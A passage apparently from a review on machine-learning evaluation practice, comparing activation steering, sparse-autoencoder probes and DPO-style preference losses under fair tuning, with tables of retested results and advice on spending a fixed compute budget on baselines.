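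| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Full SFT | 0.71 | not run | 0.68 |
| LoRA (adapters) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (the paper's new method) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Prompting worked best in most comparisons, and its lead grew with model size. Full SFT was tested on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model, so its average isn't strictly comparable with the others.

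Difference in means is a very simple steering method. It averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and adds the result to the activations as the model generates text. The 144 example texts per concept cost less than one cent. Difference in means still beat the autoencoders, which take far more computation to train.

The benchmark also tested how well methods detect a concept in a text, measured by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. Difference in means scored 0.94, a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.91, and the autoencoders scored 0.70. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to choose the best autoencoder feature for each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.92, but they steered no better than before.

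Unusually for a paper that introduces a method, it includes a table in which the method, ReFT-r1, loses to prompting. The paper could have left out prompting and accurately reported that ReFT-r1 was more than twice as good as any other technique for steering through activations, but most readers would then have got the wrong impression of how useful it was.

### Replies in defense of autoencoders

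The autoencoders were also baselines in AxBench, so its result depends on how well researchers used them. Wu and colleagues concede that the automatically written labels for the autoencoders' features are often shallow, and that this accounts for part of the autoencoders' poor result.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many features respond to the model's input but have little influence on its output. They strengthen a feature during one pass through the model, measure how much this raises the probability of the words linked to it, and discard features with little effect. The table gives scores on the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B.

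| Layer | SAE in AxBench | SAE in the new set-up, unfiltered | SAE, strictest filter | Prompting in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| 31 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from filtering. But at layer 31, about three quarters of the increase over AxBench was present before any filtering, so it must come from other differences in the set-up. Filtering accounts for more of the increase at layer 20. The filtered scores also seem to average only over features that pass the filter, whereas the other methods were scored on every concept. Even with these advantages, the autoencoders scored about half as high as prompting.

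In a second reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums but still trailed prompting.

One weakness of this comparison is that the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, possibly because they are easier for the model to understand, and LoRA might have improved too. The autoencoders also got far more tuning. For each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, 400 in all, while prompting needed only 20. They say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing it separately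 for each concept.

Other work confirms that autoencoders are hard to set up well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) note that each feature needs its own steering strength, which researchers find by trying many values. Khan and colleagues were partly able to predict from the autoencoder's weights which features would need strong intervention, which might reduce the effort of searching.

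The original AxBench scores were therefore probably too low for autoencoders, but neither reply has overturned AxBench's conclusion about prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow prompts. The objection is good if the aim is to understand the model, because a feature that changes the model's behavior in the expected way reveals something that a prompt doesn't. It is weaker if the aim is to control the model, because users can simply write the prompt. Some newer papers now include prompting as a standard comparison. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for instance, marks in its results which steering methods outperform prompting.

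### Probing, and a gain that shrank with a better baseline

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a language model's activations. Probes could help monitor models, and autoencoder features seemed a promising input for them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets. They compared probes built on autoencoder features with five standard methods that used the activations directly, such as logistic regression, and tried ten settings for each method.

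They asked whether adding autoencoders helps someone who already has the standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and tested it on separate data, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of training data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Autoencoders didn't help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. With wrong labels or changed test texts, where validation scores are unreliable, they compared the probes directly, and logistic regression generally did better.

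Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. To see why, Kantamneni and colleagues changed which parts of the text each probe could use:

| Autoencoder probe reads | Standard probe reads | Datasets won by the autoencoder probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

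The autoencoder probe won nine times as many comparisons when it alone had access to the whole text. More than half of those wins disappeared when the standard probe also had a suitable way to use the whole text. The Anthropic team's baseline did read every token, but it combined them by taking the maximum of each activation value separately, which works poorly for ordinary activations.

In the study, an autoencoder feature led the researchers to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as correct. This looked like a distinctive use for autoencoders until the researchers found that logistic regression could identify such sentences too. The feature still classified the mislabeled sentences considerably more accurately.

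Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who co-wrote the study, had helped build the autoencoders it tested. They had good reason to want a positive result, which makes the negative one more credible. However, the result covers only one use of autoencoders, and the researchers accept that further work might improve the probes.

### Cheap baselines for an alignment paper

Alignment papers that compare a new loss with DPO and its variants could add simple methods at little cost. The SimPO table, for example, has eight trained baselines but none of these three:

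- **Prompting** means asking the starting model for the desired behavior, with an instruction or a few examples. It needs no training, only some effort to write a good prompt.
- **SFT on the preferred answers** trains the model to imitate the better answer in each preference pair and ignores the worse one. It needs no reference model and no β, so the learning rate and the number of passes are the main settings.
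- **Best-of-n sampling** has the starting model write n answers to each prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model itself isn't trained at all.

Prompting is the simple baseline with the strongest evidence behind it. It came first in AxBench, and simply asking a model for more detail raised its score on Arena-Hard. A prompted baseline would show whether a new method achieved anything that an instruction couldn't. Prompting probably works less well when the behavior is hard to describe or when users try to talk the model out of it.

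AxBench also gives some evidence about SFT. Its fine-tuning baselines learned only from answers that contained the concept, much like SFT on preferred answers. On the 2-billion-parameter model, full SFT averaged 0.68, close to the 0.71 for prompting and ahead of ReFT-r1's 0.57. However, mentioning a concept is easy to imitate. SFT should do worse when the answers in a preference pair differ in subtle ways that only the comparison reveals.

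Best-of-n is most useful as a yardstick for methods that train on a reward model. Suppose F is the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of that answer by n·F^(n−1), as long as there are no ties. The KL divergence from the starting model is then

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 1.8 for n = 16. PPO's penalty uses the same measure of distance, so researchers can check whether their trained model earns more reward than best-of-n at an equal distance. If it doesn't, the reward model deserves most of the credit for the improvement. On AlpacaEval 2, best-of-16 takes 12,880 answers and no training. The drawback is that every user's request also takes 16 answers, so a trained model that only matches best-of-16 is still far cheaper to run. A large n also tends to pick out answers that the reward model overrates.

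When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with SFT on preferred answers and with best-of-n sampling. On a set of dialogue prompts, DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better. Among the methods that didn't require sampling many answers per prompt, only DPO produced answers that the judge favored over the preferred answers in the dataset. Many of DPO's successors have not been tested against these simple methods.

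## What happens when preference methods are tuned equally

According to *RainbowPO*, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO were all introduced with reported gains over DPO. The gains came from different models, data and settings, so nobody can rank the methods by comparing the papers. The fairest retests use the same set-up for every method and tune the settings for each one separately. Some retests only give every method the same settings, which is a much weaker test.

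### Eight methods under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues retested DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, along with the less common NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on UltraChat, then trained them on UltraFeedback with each method. They also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summarizing Reddit posts and Qwen 2.5 models on solving math problems.

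The plan was to try at least six values of β and four learning rates per method, or about 24 runs for each model, but the actual numbers varied. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO and IPO had 18 combinations each, SimPO had 7, ORPO 24, and the other four between 24 and 36. The table shows each method's best model. All figures are percentages, and math scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | Type of loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Math, 14B |
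|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.27 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.82 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.18 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.65 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (modified) | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.25 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.15 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.21 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
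| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.19 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (modified) | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.82 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On the 3B model, the choice of method made little difference. Seven of the eight methods won 90% to 93% of the summary comparisons, and with 500 posts the standard error of such a score is about 1.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, all eight methods scored within 1.1 points of one another.

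At 8B, SimPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues had reported leads of 3.8 and 7.5 points, using the same training data and the slightly older Llama 3. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank mostly because DPO did better. DPO raised the SFT model's win rate by 16.6 points here, compared with 12.0 in the SimPO paper, while SimPO's improvement grew only from 15.8 to 17.4 points.

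Better tuning of DPO is a likely reason, though the newer starting model may have helped too. The retest also favored DPO by trying 18 settings for it and only 7 for SimPO. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 18 tries beats the best of 7 by about 0.9 points on average. SimPO's true advantage in this set-up could therefore be closer to 2 points than to 1. On Mistral 7B, where SimPO got a much wider search, it had the best Arena-Hard score of all eight methods, but IPO had the best AlpacaEval 2 score.

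### What ORPO was missing

The version of ORPO in the table differs slightly from the one Hong and colleagues proposed, which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the original with a two-stage version on Llama 3.1 8B. They used only the preferred answers from UltraFeedback for the separate SFT stage, so the two-stage version used no additional data.

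| Training | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% |
| SFT first, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
| SFT first, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% |
| SFT first, then DPO | 23.4% |

Adding a separate SFT stage raised the win rate only when the SFT term was also removed from the loss. One plausible reason is that ORPO's preference term already contains a part that raises the probability of the preferred answer, so the SFT term adds more imitation training than the model needs. *RainbowPO* similarly reports that a version of DPO lost 4.4 points when an SFT term was added.

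Extra tuning can't explain the improvement, because the search for the successful two-stage version covered only three learning rates, while the search for the one-stage version covered up to 24 combinations of learning rate, weight and number of passes. DPO still led ORPO by 2.2 points on two measures, the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate and Arena-Hard.

The second change was to add a β. ORPO scores an answer by its log-odds, r = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability after a correction for length. The modified preference term is

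loss = −log σ( β r(y_w) − β r(y_l) )

and β = 1 gives back the original. As in DPO, a smaller β makes the loss keep pushing the two answers apart for longer. After SFT on UltraChat, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate on the 8B model by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. ASFT had been only about 2 points better than the SFT model before this, so anyone who tested it at β = 1 would have concluded that it barely worked. On summaries, its win rate rose from about 44% to 87%. Picking the best of six β values on the test prompts adds some luck to these gains, but nowhere near this much.

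In the retest, scoring answers by their odds, as ORPO does, worked about as well as DPO's comparison with a reference model. But training in one stage, ORPO's main practical attraction, did much worse than SFT followed by DPO. Papers that beat one-stage ORPO may therefore have tested the published method fairly while providing little evidence about scoring by odds.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

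The clearest difference in the 8B results is that every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The same was true on Mistral 7B.

All eight methods give each answer a score r. In DPO, the score is the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. A pointwise loss has one term that favors a high score for the preferred answer and another that favors a low score for the rejected answer. ASFT, for example, uses the same log-odds as ORPO in a pointwise loss. With β = 1, the two forms are

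pairwise loss = −log σ( r_w − r_l )

pointwise loss = −log σ( r_w ) − log σ( −r_l )

Suppose the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. If training lowers both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays at 0.13 because the difference is still 2. The pointwise loss falls to 0.63. A pointwise loss can therefore reward the model for shifting both scores together without improving the ranking.

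The derivatives show the same thing for any pair. The sum of a loss's derivatives with respect to r_w and r_l is the rate at which the loss changes when both scores shift equally. For a pairwise loss, the two derivatives cancel. For the pointwise loss above, the sum is σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) − 1, which is 0.68 when the scores are 3 and 1, and zero when they are 1 and −1.

Answers to some prompts score higher on average than answers to others. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to remove these differences, which leaves less for telling good answers from bad ones. The model can do both on an easy task and neither well on a very hard one, so the two kinds of loss give similar results in both cases. Pairwise losses should then have an advantage only at medium difficulty.

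The researchers tested the idea on tiny neural networks that ranked pairs of numbers, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. When the data had no differences between prompts, all the losses did equally well. When the data did have such differences, pairwise losses did best in medium-sized networks, but the gap closed in larger ones.

This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism causes the gap in language models. The researchers had no independent measure of difficulty and inferred from the results that summaries were easy and that chat was hard for the 3B model. An explanation that predicts a gap only at medium difficulty can fit many patterns if difficulty is judged after seeing the results. The researchers did measure how much scores differed between prompts in the real models. These differences were larger for the pairwise models at 8B, as expected, but the results at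 3B were mixed.

### How well the pairwise advantage holds up

The evidence that pairwise methods do better is stronger than the evidence for why they do. More tuning can't explain the advantage at 8B, because the pointwise methods were tuned over at least as many hyperparameter combinations as any pairwise method. The advantage also doesn't depend on one lucky setting. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings on AlpacaEval 2, the lowest pairwise average (ORPO, 25.7%) was still above the highest pointwise one (Cal-DPO, 22.8%). ORPO had the best single run of any method but the lowest average among the pairwise methods, which is a reason for caution about rankings within that group.

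They also tested how unusual the split was by comparing it with all 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The division into pairwise and pointwise gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. The result was the same on MT-Bench, where they used another judge, Kimi K2.5. At 3B, the p-value was 0.014 on Arena-Hard but 0.057 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.44 on MT-Bench.

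The eight methods differ in more than the kind of loss they use, so the most informative comparisons are between methods that use the same score with different kinds of loss. ORPO and ASFT are one such pair. For the math tests, the researchers built two more pairs, using scores from AlphaPO and f-DPO.

| Score used | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
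| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise version did better in all six comparisons, by less than a point at 7B and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14B. A program checks these answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the difference.

The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. At 8B, three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might also have improved with a higher one. On the Qwen models, SimPO did best at β = 20, the largest value tried, so its math scores may be too low.

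The ranking also depends on the SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the training from SFT models that had seen only part of UltraChat, without retuning the methods. With 3% of the data, ASFT overtook both ORPO and SimPO, though DPO and IPO stayed ahead. With 10%, all methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset, so researchers on a small budget can shorten the SFT stage considerably without losing much performance.

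### Twenty losses at default settings

Li covered more losses but didn't tune them. Li compared DPO with 19 variants on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, with five runs each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the scores are the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that the trained models solved.

| Method | Score | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
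| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

If all 19 variants were as good as DPO, about one of them would still differ significantly from DPO at the usual 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it did worse. Li concludes from this that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

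The data don't support a conclusion that strong. ORPO's lead has an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The Bonferroni correction widens the interval to roughly −2 to 10, which includes both zero and a large improvement. Because scores varied so much between runs, a variant would typically have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach significance after the correction. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which can't be right when DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

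The result changes under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With that limit set at 10%, ORPO and DPOP count as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse. Both corrections are valid. Bonferroni suits someone who wants to avoid even one false claim, but failing it is poor evidence that a variant has no effect.

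For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, which Li attributes to the bug that kept the data in the same order. Identical models should get identical scores, since the test used no random sampling. Yet the reported scores for every loss function have a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Li does not explain this variation, so the p-values may be unreliable.

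After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. All three IPO runs (52.0% to 52.5%) scored higher than all three DPO runs (48.2% to 49.6%). If the two methods were equally good, this would happen 5% of the time, so the result is modest evidence that IPO was better than DPO in this set-up.

### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but the listed configuration uses the same learning rate and β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. β affects these losses differently. In IPO, for example, it sets a fixed target margin between preferred and rejected responses of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1.

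The settings were especially unsuitable for SimPO, which trains toward a target margin of γ/β between the preferred and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept this ratio at 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, following a recommendation by Meng and colleagues. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 0.5, the target is for tokens in the preferred answer to be typically about 1.6 times as likely as those in the rejected one, and a ratio of 5 raises this to about 150 times. SimPO's last place is therefore weak evidence against the method, although it does show how badly the method can fail with unsuitable settings.

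The test also measured correct answers to school math problems, while most of these methods were designed to learn what people prefer. Li's other benchmarks add little to the ranking. On MATH, five methods finished within 0.54 points of one another, less than the standard error of a single score (0.62 points). Li counts SimPO's rise to second place there as a change in the ranking, but it could easily be chance. On general reasoning tests, all the trained models scored almost the same as the starting model. Training on school math had barely affected those abilities, so the tests were unlikely to distinguish the methods.

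### A ranking that changed with model size

In the same study, the ranking of the methods almost reversed between the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The usual GSM8K score requires the answer in an expected format. Li also rescored the models with a looser rule that can find answers in other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
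| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 7B, SimPO ranks first under the strict scoring rule but fourth under the loose one, and its lead over DPO under the strict rule is only 26 problems. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal. But part of the reversal appears under both rules, with SFT falling from first place to last and DPO rising from fourth to at least second.

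At 3B, whether training appears to help depends on the scoring rule. SFT raised the strict score from 10.7% to about 18% but lowered the loose score from 62.9% to 44.3%. The starting model solved most of the problems but wrote the answers in the wrong format. A paper that used only the strict score would have reported a gain, even though training made the model worse at finding the right answer.

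Li cites a 2025 benchmark by Spangher and colleagues with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, or about 200 runs per algorithm. That leaves far more room for tuning than any study above. But according to Li, all the runs used models of a single size, so the benchmark couldn't have revealed a reversal like the one above.

### Which parts of the new losses help

Retesting complete methods can show that they differ without showing why. *RainbowPO*, presented at ICLR 2025, splits more than ten DPO variants into seven kinds of component and tests them separately. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers, which a reward model had scored. They added six of the components to DPO alone and five to DPO with length normalization (dividing each log-ratio by the answer's length). The figures are changes in the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points.

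| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | – |
| Mixed reference model | −1.70 | +3.18 |
| Less weight on uncertain pairs | −0.74 | +1.65 |
| Fixed margin | −0.18 | −1.50 |
| Resampled preference pairs | +0.99 | −1.05 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −2.35 | not run |
| SFT term | not run | −4.37 |

Only two of the six components tested on plain DPO raised the score. Four of the six were also tested with length normalization. The fixed margin lowered the score both times, while the other three raised or lowered it depending on whether length normalization was present. Armstrong and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in search engines. However, an uncorrected win rate in this experiment has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so several of these changes could be due to chance.

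The mixed reference model shows how closely SimPO and DPO are related. The researchers wrote one loss that contains both. It applies −log σ to

β × (M − αR) − (1 − α)γ

where M is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one in average log-probability per token under the trained model, and R is the same lead under the reference model. With α = 0, the reference model drops out and the loss is SimPO. With α = 1, the margin drops out and it is DPO with length normalization. The best result came from α = 0.25, so neither method was the best choice on this scale.

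The same work compares SimPO and DPO directly, and the result changed when the researchers trained with both methods for longer and adjusted their settings. The table gives SimPO's lead over DPO in points.

| Judge and score | One pass through the data | Three passes, adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | 6.5 | 0.8 |
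| Llama 3 70B, uncorrected | 0.2 | −1.7 |

DPO improved by 5.7 points on the first measure with the extra training, while SimPO gained little. Meng and colleagues had given every method the same single pass through the data, which may have held DPO back. How much of SimPO's lead remains depends on the judge and the length correction. After three passes, DPO's answers were on average 24% longer than SimPO's. Shorter answers are an advantage for users who want them, and the length-controlled score with GPT-4 Turbo as judge rewards SimPO for this.

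*RainbowPO* also introduces its own method, which combines length normalization, the mixed reference model and the weighting of pairs. After one training pass, it beat SimPO by 0.1 points. After three, its win rate was 51.7%, compared with SimPO's 48.4%. The researchers chose components and settings partly by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, so some of this 3.3-point lead comes from luck with the prompts, and the method needs retesting as much as the earlier ones did.

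### A reimplementation that found a gain

Retests don't always make a reported improvement disappear. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) from its published description. DNO's theory treats alignment as a game between two models and looks for a strategy that no other model beats more than half the time. The practical version is close to DPO in repeated rounds:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a stronger "teacher" model contributes one more.
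2. A language model rates all the answers.
3. The program pairs answers whose ratings differ by enough, and adds some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. The model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, and the result starts the next round.

After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The original DNO result was 33% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but that was against GPT-4 Turbo and after six rounds with about ten times as many prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable. The new study does confirm that another team could follow the recipe and get a large improvement on two other models.

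It is less clear whether the improvement comes from DNO's algorithm. In separate experiments, removing the teacher's answers, removing the old pairs, or accepting only pairs in which the teacher's answer won lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of answers per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1 points, so the source of the data seems to matter more than the amount of sampling. Tsai and colleagues didn't run SFT on the same teacher's answers, a simple baseline that would have shown how much of the gain came from imitating GPT-4o. GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, which adds to the uncertainty.

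### Claimed and retested gains

The table compares claimed leads over DPO with retested leads, in points. The first retest is the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, and the second is the single-pass comparison in *RainbowPO* on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both use AlpacaEval 2. The last is Li's test of default settings on GSM8K with a 1.5B model. A dash in the second column means that no claimed lead comes from a test similar enough to compare.

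| Method | Claimed lead | Tuned, 8B | One pass, 8B Instruct | Defaults, 1.5B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3.8 (AlpacaEval 2) | +0.8 | +10.0 | −11.5 |
| KTO | 13.5 (school math) | not run | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| ORPO | – | +1.4 (modified) | −15.0 | +4.1 |
| IPO | – | +1.4 | −3.2 | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | – | −3.6 | not run | +2.4 |
| ASFT | – | −6.0 (modified) | not run | not run |

No method with more than one retest result beat DPO every time, and ASFT lost its only retest. SimPO's first pair of figures is the closest match between a claim and a retest, and there its lead fell from 3.8 points to 0.8. KTO's claim is harder to check because Li used different models and training data. With the bug fixed, KTO led DPO on GSM8K by 2.1 points at 1.5B but trailed by 3.6 at 7B.

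ORPO's results vary almost as widely as SimPO's. In the single-pass comparison, ORPO scored 22.91%, almost the same as the starting model's 22.92% before training. The run may have failed, or the SFT term may have held ORPO back again. The tuned comparison, which removed that term, is the only one of the three in which researchers investigated ORPO's poor performance before ranking it.

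## Making and reading a comparison on a fixed budget

Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days to retest eight methods. Few academic groups could do the same, but a group with four A100s and about two weeks can make a fair comparison if it tests fewer methods.

### Spending $3,000

Suppose a researcher has $3,000 and a new variant of DPO for an 8-billion-parameter model. At the earlier estimate of $72 per training run, the money pays for about 40 runs. The researcher might spend 24 on the new method and two on each of eight baselines. If all the methods were equally good and scores varied between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the new method's best score would beat each baseline's best score by 2.8 points on average.

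Trying eight settings for each of four methods takes 32 runs and removes this bias. The new method's best score will be about 1 point lower than after 24 tries, and the results table will be shorter. The researcher should keep DPO, because the new method modifies it, along with the strongest rival that fits the budget, here SimPO, and a simple method such as SFT on the preferred answers. Prompting the starting model needs no training, so it can stay in the comparison too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar range of baselines, from hand-written rules to the strongest learning algorithms. It also tells researchers to state how many tuning runs each method had, which takes no extra compute.

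With so few tries, random search usually works better than a grid. A grid of eight settings might cover four learning rates and two values of β, while eight random settings cover eight different values of each. If the learning rate matters much more than β, half of the grid's runs add little because they repeat a learning rate already tried. Eight random settings have a 90% chance of including one from the best quarter of the range and a 57% chance of including one from the best tenth.

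That only helps if the range is sensible. The researcher can start from the values each method's inventors recommend. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, the researcher should extend it, for the baselines as well as the new method. Rendle and colleagues list whether to extend or refine a grid among the decisions that take experience with a method.

They also ask whether researchers can search for settings on a small model and transfer them to a larger one. A run with a 1-billion-parameter model takes roughly an eighth of the compute of a full-size run, so 24 small runs take about as much as three full-size ones. But small models are a poor guide to which *method* is best, as SimPO's move from last place to first in Li's experiments showed.

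Settings for a single method may transfer better from a small model to a large one, especially if the data, batch size and type of training stay the same. The type of training matters because adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training. A cautious researcher would use the small model only to discard settings that clearly fail, then run a good and a mediocre setting on the large model to see whether the good one still does better.

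Judging can also be split between a cheap judge, which is good enough for choosing settings, and an expensive one, which scores the final models. The search should use different prompts from the final test, so that a setting that got lucky on the search prompts doesn't keep that advantage. Using two judges also reduces the advantage of a setting chosen because it suits the first judge's biases, though two judges from the same company may share some biases.

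The researcher uses the last eight runs to retrain the new method and the best baseline, each at its best setting with four new seeds, and averages the results for each. The averages leave out each method's top-scoring run from the search, because its score was probably partly due to luck.

| Step | Training runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random settings for each of four methods | 32 | $2,304 |
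| Scoring those 32 models with GPT-6 Luna | – | $3 |
| Four new seeds for the new method and the best baseline | 8 | $576 |
| Scoring 11 final models with GPT-6 Astra on AlpacaEval 2 | – | $107 |
| Total | 40 | $2,990 |

The 11 final models are the eight retrained ones, the best models of the other two methods, and the prompted starting model.

This comparison is fair but not very precise. With paired verdicts and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.8 points. With only one seed per method, the difference would have to be 9.0 points for the same chance of detection. Dropping one of the four seeds for each method would free enough of the budget for three times as many prompts, which lowers the detectable difference to 5.2 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is only 1 point, the same change lowers it from 4.7 to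 3.4 points.

The best split therefore depends on how much results vary between seeds, which is worth measuring early. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, watched experts work on machine learning problems with limited compute. The strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

### Reading a claim of 24.0 against 20.5

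In an invented example from the reader's side, a paper reports that its new method wins 24.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO wins 20.5%, a gain of 3.5 points. According to the appendix, the researchers tried 24 settings for the new method and ran DPO once, with settings "from earlier work". They trained each final model with one seed.

The reader wants to know how much of the gain would survive if DPO had also had 24 tries. If DPO's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ between settings, the answer is

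gain left = 3.5 − σ (c₂₄ − c_k)

where k is the number of random settings tried for DPO and c_k is, as before, the expected highest of k standard normal draws (0 for one draw, 1.03 for four and 1.95 for 24).

| How the researchers set DPO | Gain left if σ = 1 | Gain left if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, no better than average | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| One good default, σ above average | 2.6 | 1.6 |
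| Best of 4 random settings | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Best of 24 random settings | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A good default helps about as much as four random tries, so the reader should check where DPO's settings came from. If they came from work that used the same model and data, the second row is a reasonable guess. If that work used a different model, the first row may be closer. Other papers that publish DPO scores for several values of β can give a rough idea of σ.

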